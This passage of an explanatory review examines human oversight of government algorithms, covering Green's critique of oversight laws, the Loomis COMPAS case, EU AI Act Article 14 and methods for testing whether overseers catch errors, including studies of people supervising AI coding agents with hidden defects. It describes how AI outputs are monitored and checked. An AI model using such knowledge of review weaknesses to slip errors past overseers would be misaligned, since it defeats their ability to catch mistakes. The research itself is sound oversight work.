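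Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The study tested one algorithm, which was given only X-rays. It measured accuracy against specialists' opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, though the main findings held under several other definitions of the right answer.

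### Fairness and other aims

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded 11 features of each experiment, such as the type of task and whether the AI provided an explanation, but not the race of the people being judged or any measure of fairness. Their averages therefore cannot show whether unequal deference is common. Noti and Chen's experiment showed that better accuracy does not guarantee fairness.

The requirement to measure the AI's performance on its own also favors studies of artificial tasks. A researcher can run an algorithm on 500 photographs and count its errors, but no child-protection agency would let an algorithm decide alone which families to investigate just to complete a comparison. The Colorado trial therefore could not have met the 2024 criteria, even though it measured injuries to children.

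Most of these experiments also had one right answer per case, and the only aim was to find it. By that standard, the leniency of Virginia's judges toward young offenders would count as error. Vaccaro and colleagues name bail as a setting where rare mistakes can be extremely harmful, and suggest measures that give each kind of error its own weight, though a court would still have to decide what those weights are.

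## Laws that rely on a human check, and Green's case against them

Many governments let officials use an algorithm on the condition that a person makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this condition protects people far less than lawmakers assume. He would instead require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that their staff can use it well.

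### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Ten others concern US criminal-justice risk tools or Allegheny County's child-protection tool. Green found the documents by searching for recent laws and following academic and news coverage, so they are not a random sample. They ask for human involvement in different ways:

- **Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone.** The best known is Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards.
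- **Fourteen emphasize the official's discretion.** All ten documents about the US risk tools do this, usually by pointing out that staff can override the score.
- **Seven require "meaningful" human involvement.** None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that the official must have the authority to disagree, understand the tool and consider other information.

Restrictions on fully automated decisions do little for the people affected by the decisions studied here, because judges and child-protection workers already have the final say. An agency that does automate its decisions can avoid the restrictions by having someone approve every output without checking it. A right to later review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and the review comes after the harm.

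Green's evidence against relying on human discretion includes his experiments with Chen, research on automation bias and records of judges overriding recommendations to release. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green considers requiring "meaningful" human involvement little better, because explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

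Some of this evidence has since changed. Green cites early work by Albright, and by Stevenson and Doleac, to argue that risk scores widened racial gaps because of how judges used their discretion. Albright later traced most of Kentucky's gap to differences between judges, and the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper found no statewide change in Virginia's. But Angelova and colleagues' later study of bail judges supports Green's broader claim about overrides.

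### Eric Loomis's sentence

Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing hearing included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing those scores along with the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

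Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores. He could confirm that the report listed the right number of arrests, but he could not find out how much each arrest affected his scores.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges can use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

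- the formula is secret;
- the scores describe groups, not individuals;
- some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders high-risk;
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

Horne had said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the court relied on this. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that isn't allowed to change any.

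The contradiction is only partial, because the same crime can justify a range of sentences. A score could help a judge choose within that range or set the conditions of supervision. But the court's limits are hard to apply, because judges may use low scores to keep people out of prison but may not use scores to decide who goes there. Suppose a judge would have imprisoned two similar offenders but spares one because of a low score. The other then goes to prison partly because of a higher score. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica that a high score would inevitably make a minimum sentence less likely. Evidence from Virginia supports this, since high scorers there received longer sentences after the state introduced a tool meant only for leniency.

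The warnings have a similar weakness. Judges learn from them that scores may be wrong, but not which scores or by how much. A judge who suspects that COMPAS overrates Black defendants can't tell whether to lower a score of 8 to 7 or to 4. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court itself had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least let an appeals court see whether they had understood the warnings.

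### False security and misplaced blame

Green also argues that a human check makes faulty tools look safe. Equivant, the vendor of COMPAS, announced the Loomis ruling under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* also quotes the court's condition that judges use the tool properly.

A human check can also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even if officers had caught nine out of ten wrong matches and accepted every right one, about 70% of the matches they accepted would have been wrong. Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to the people who chose the system.

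These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. To show that oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse tools, researchers would have to compare places with and without such rules. Blame can also move the other way, from judges to the tool, if judges use a recommendation or a low score to defend their decisions. An official who overrides the tool loses that defense, which makes a right to override less useful than it seems.

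### Can people oversee a tool outside the laboratory?

Oversight was especially hard in Green and Chen's first experiment because participants knew almost nothing relevant that the tool had not already used. They could only guess whether its calibrated probabilities were too high or too low.

Officials sometimes have an easier task than predicting better than the tool, as when the Allegheny County worker knew that a child was already in custody. Green acknowledges that the county's workers caught many of the tool's errors, but treats them as an exception. They may instead be typical of officials who have good information that the tool lacks. But extra information is not enough, since most of the bail judges had some and still did worse than the algorithm.

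Few studies examine human oversight in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and that much of the other literature is conceptual. This makes it risky to conclude either that oversight fails everywhere or that it works in any particular office.

The best answer to Green is to ask what makes oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes conditions that include the power to change what the system does, an understanding of its limits, and intentions that suit the role. A court that finds one of these missing can try to supply it. Green agrees that better design could help, though he calls the improvement an open question and doubts that it would be enough. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff,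 and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. This objection is strong when staff and tool have the same information, and weaker when staff know something the tool doesn't take into account.

Much also depends on what the agency would do otherwise. Green and Chen's participants who saw the score did worse than the score alone but better than those who didn't see it. This is evidence against relying on people to correct a tool, but not against showing the score to an official who would otherwise decide without it.

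### What accuracy studies leave out

Human review can serve purposes other than accuracy. A reviewer can listen to an explanation, correct a wrong record and take responsibility for the decision. Green notes that people find it dehumanizing to have an algorithm judge them, and that automated decisions often come without notice or a real chance to object. Someone might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate decision from a person who has to give reasons.

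But requiring a person to decide does not guarantee any of this. A Kentucky defendant usually has no part in the telephone call in which a judge decides bail. Horne could give reasons for Loomis's sentence but could not have explained how COMPAS reached its scores. A law meant to protect dignity or the right to object would do better to require notice, reasons and a prompt hearing.

Appeals also need their own measure of success. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 100 people high-risk, ten of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects eight of those ratings. The reviewer is right in 80% of the reviewed cases, but 92 people still have the wrong rating.

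### Green's alternative

Green proposes replacing blanket rules about human oversight with a two-stage process. In the first stage, the agency must justify the tool in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, Green would ban however accurate they become. For others, the right arrangement depends on how trustworthy the tool is and how much the decision calls for individual judgment:

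| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only people, with the tool where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only people, with the tool where research shows a benefit |

If people will use the tool, developers first test it with laypeople and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency can adopt it only if the tests suggest that it improves decisions and that people can perform the oversight the agency relies on. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial gaps.

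In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the tool. A city could follow Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Laboratory tests would catch some problems, but no laboratory test with randomly assigned cases could have revealed Kentucky's racial gap, which came mostly from differences between judges. A field trial might reveal such a gap, but it means using the tool on real people, so the approval process would have to allow limited trials like the one in Colorado.

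Green also puts the burden of proof on the agency, so it could not adopt a tool on inconclusive evidence. Evidence on fairness will often be inconclusive, because detecting a small change in a racial gap takes a far larger trial than Dane County's. This caution makes sense when officials already decide reasonably well, but it can block a useful tool when they don't, as Allegheny County's racial gap before the tool suggests. Green replies that an agency that rejects a tool can still pursue other reforms.

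Pennsylvania's sentencing tool shows why such tools need testing as well as public review. Public criticism led the state to remove the controversial parts, and few of the judges Pruss interviewed regularly consulted the version that remained. Trying that version with a few judges first would probably have revealed the problem.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in credit scoring, hiring and public administration. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the systems' developers, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 requires the organizations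 that use the systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

This goes further than requiring a person to take part. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgment is not an overseer. It defines an overseer as someone who monitors the process and can step in, without having to decide each case. A supervisor who reviews hundreds of decisions together could notice a racial pattern that a judge deciding one case at a time would miss. But Article 14 also covers people who use a system's recommendations to make their own decisions, so it relies on the judge as well.

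The clause on automation bias is the weakest part, because being aware of a bias does not remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that warns hotline workers about overreliance still can't give them more time for each report.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This could prevent some mistaken arrests like the one in Detroit, but national or EU lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

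These duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, just before that deadline. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets new dates:

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
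| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin | August 2, 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

A welfare agency could therefore keep using an existing high-risk tool without meeting the oversight rules until August 2030. A private lender's existing system is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

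### Testing the overseers

Article 14 does not say how to check that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether staff have had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office could tick every box and still miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers could measure whether staff detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives better evidence but takes expertise and money, and results from one office may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

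A test of whether staff catch wrong risk scores could use closed cases. Nobody can tell from one outcome whether a 30% score was wrong, but a tester can enter false information about a person's record and see whether staff notice that the score doesn't fit the file. The test must also count how often they reject correct scores. If 10 of 100 scores are wrong and an official overrides half of all scores at random, the official will catch about five errors but also reject about 45 correct scores. Including enough Black and white defendants with the same scores would also test for unequal deference.

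Researchers already run similar tests on people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent on programming tasks, some with hidden defects. The study separately measured how well participants thought they had checked the work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues show why these measures need to be separate in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Their new review screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so an agency that only asked staff whether the screen helped would have approved it.

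A test can also show how much staff time a tool will need. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting the reliability, review burden and cost of a particular combination of people and AI instead of certifying the AI alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example from that work in which two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews in an office with 1,000 cases.

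Sending only uncertain cases to staff, without showing them the predictions, would save time. But in *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that withholding these predictions risks unlawful discrimination under UK law, because uncertain predictions may be more common for under-represented groups. They prefer to show officials every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they don't know whether this improves decisions.

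Their measure treats predictions near 50% as the most uncertain. The tool in Green and Chen's first experiment gave scores from 10% to 60%, so a rule that flagged scores of 40% or more as uncertain would flag only higher-risk defendants. A group with higher average scores would get more flags even if the tool were equally accurate for everyone. An agency would need to test how staff respond to the flags for each group, and repeat the test as staff change. Newer workers in Allegheny County followed the scores more closely than senior ones, so a good result with senior workers might not hold for their successors.
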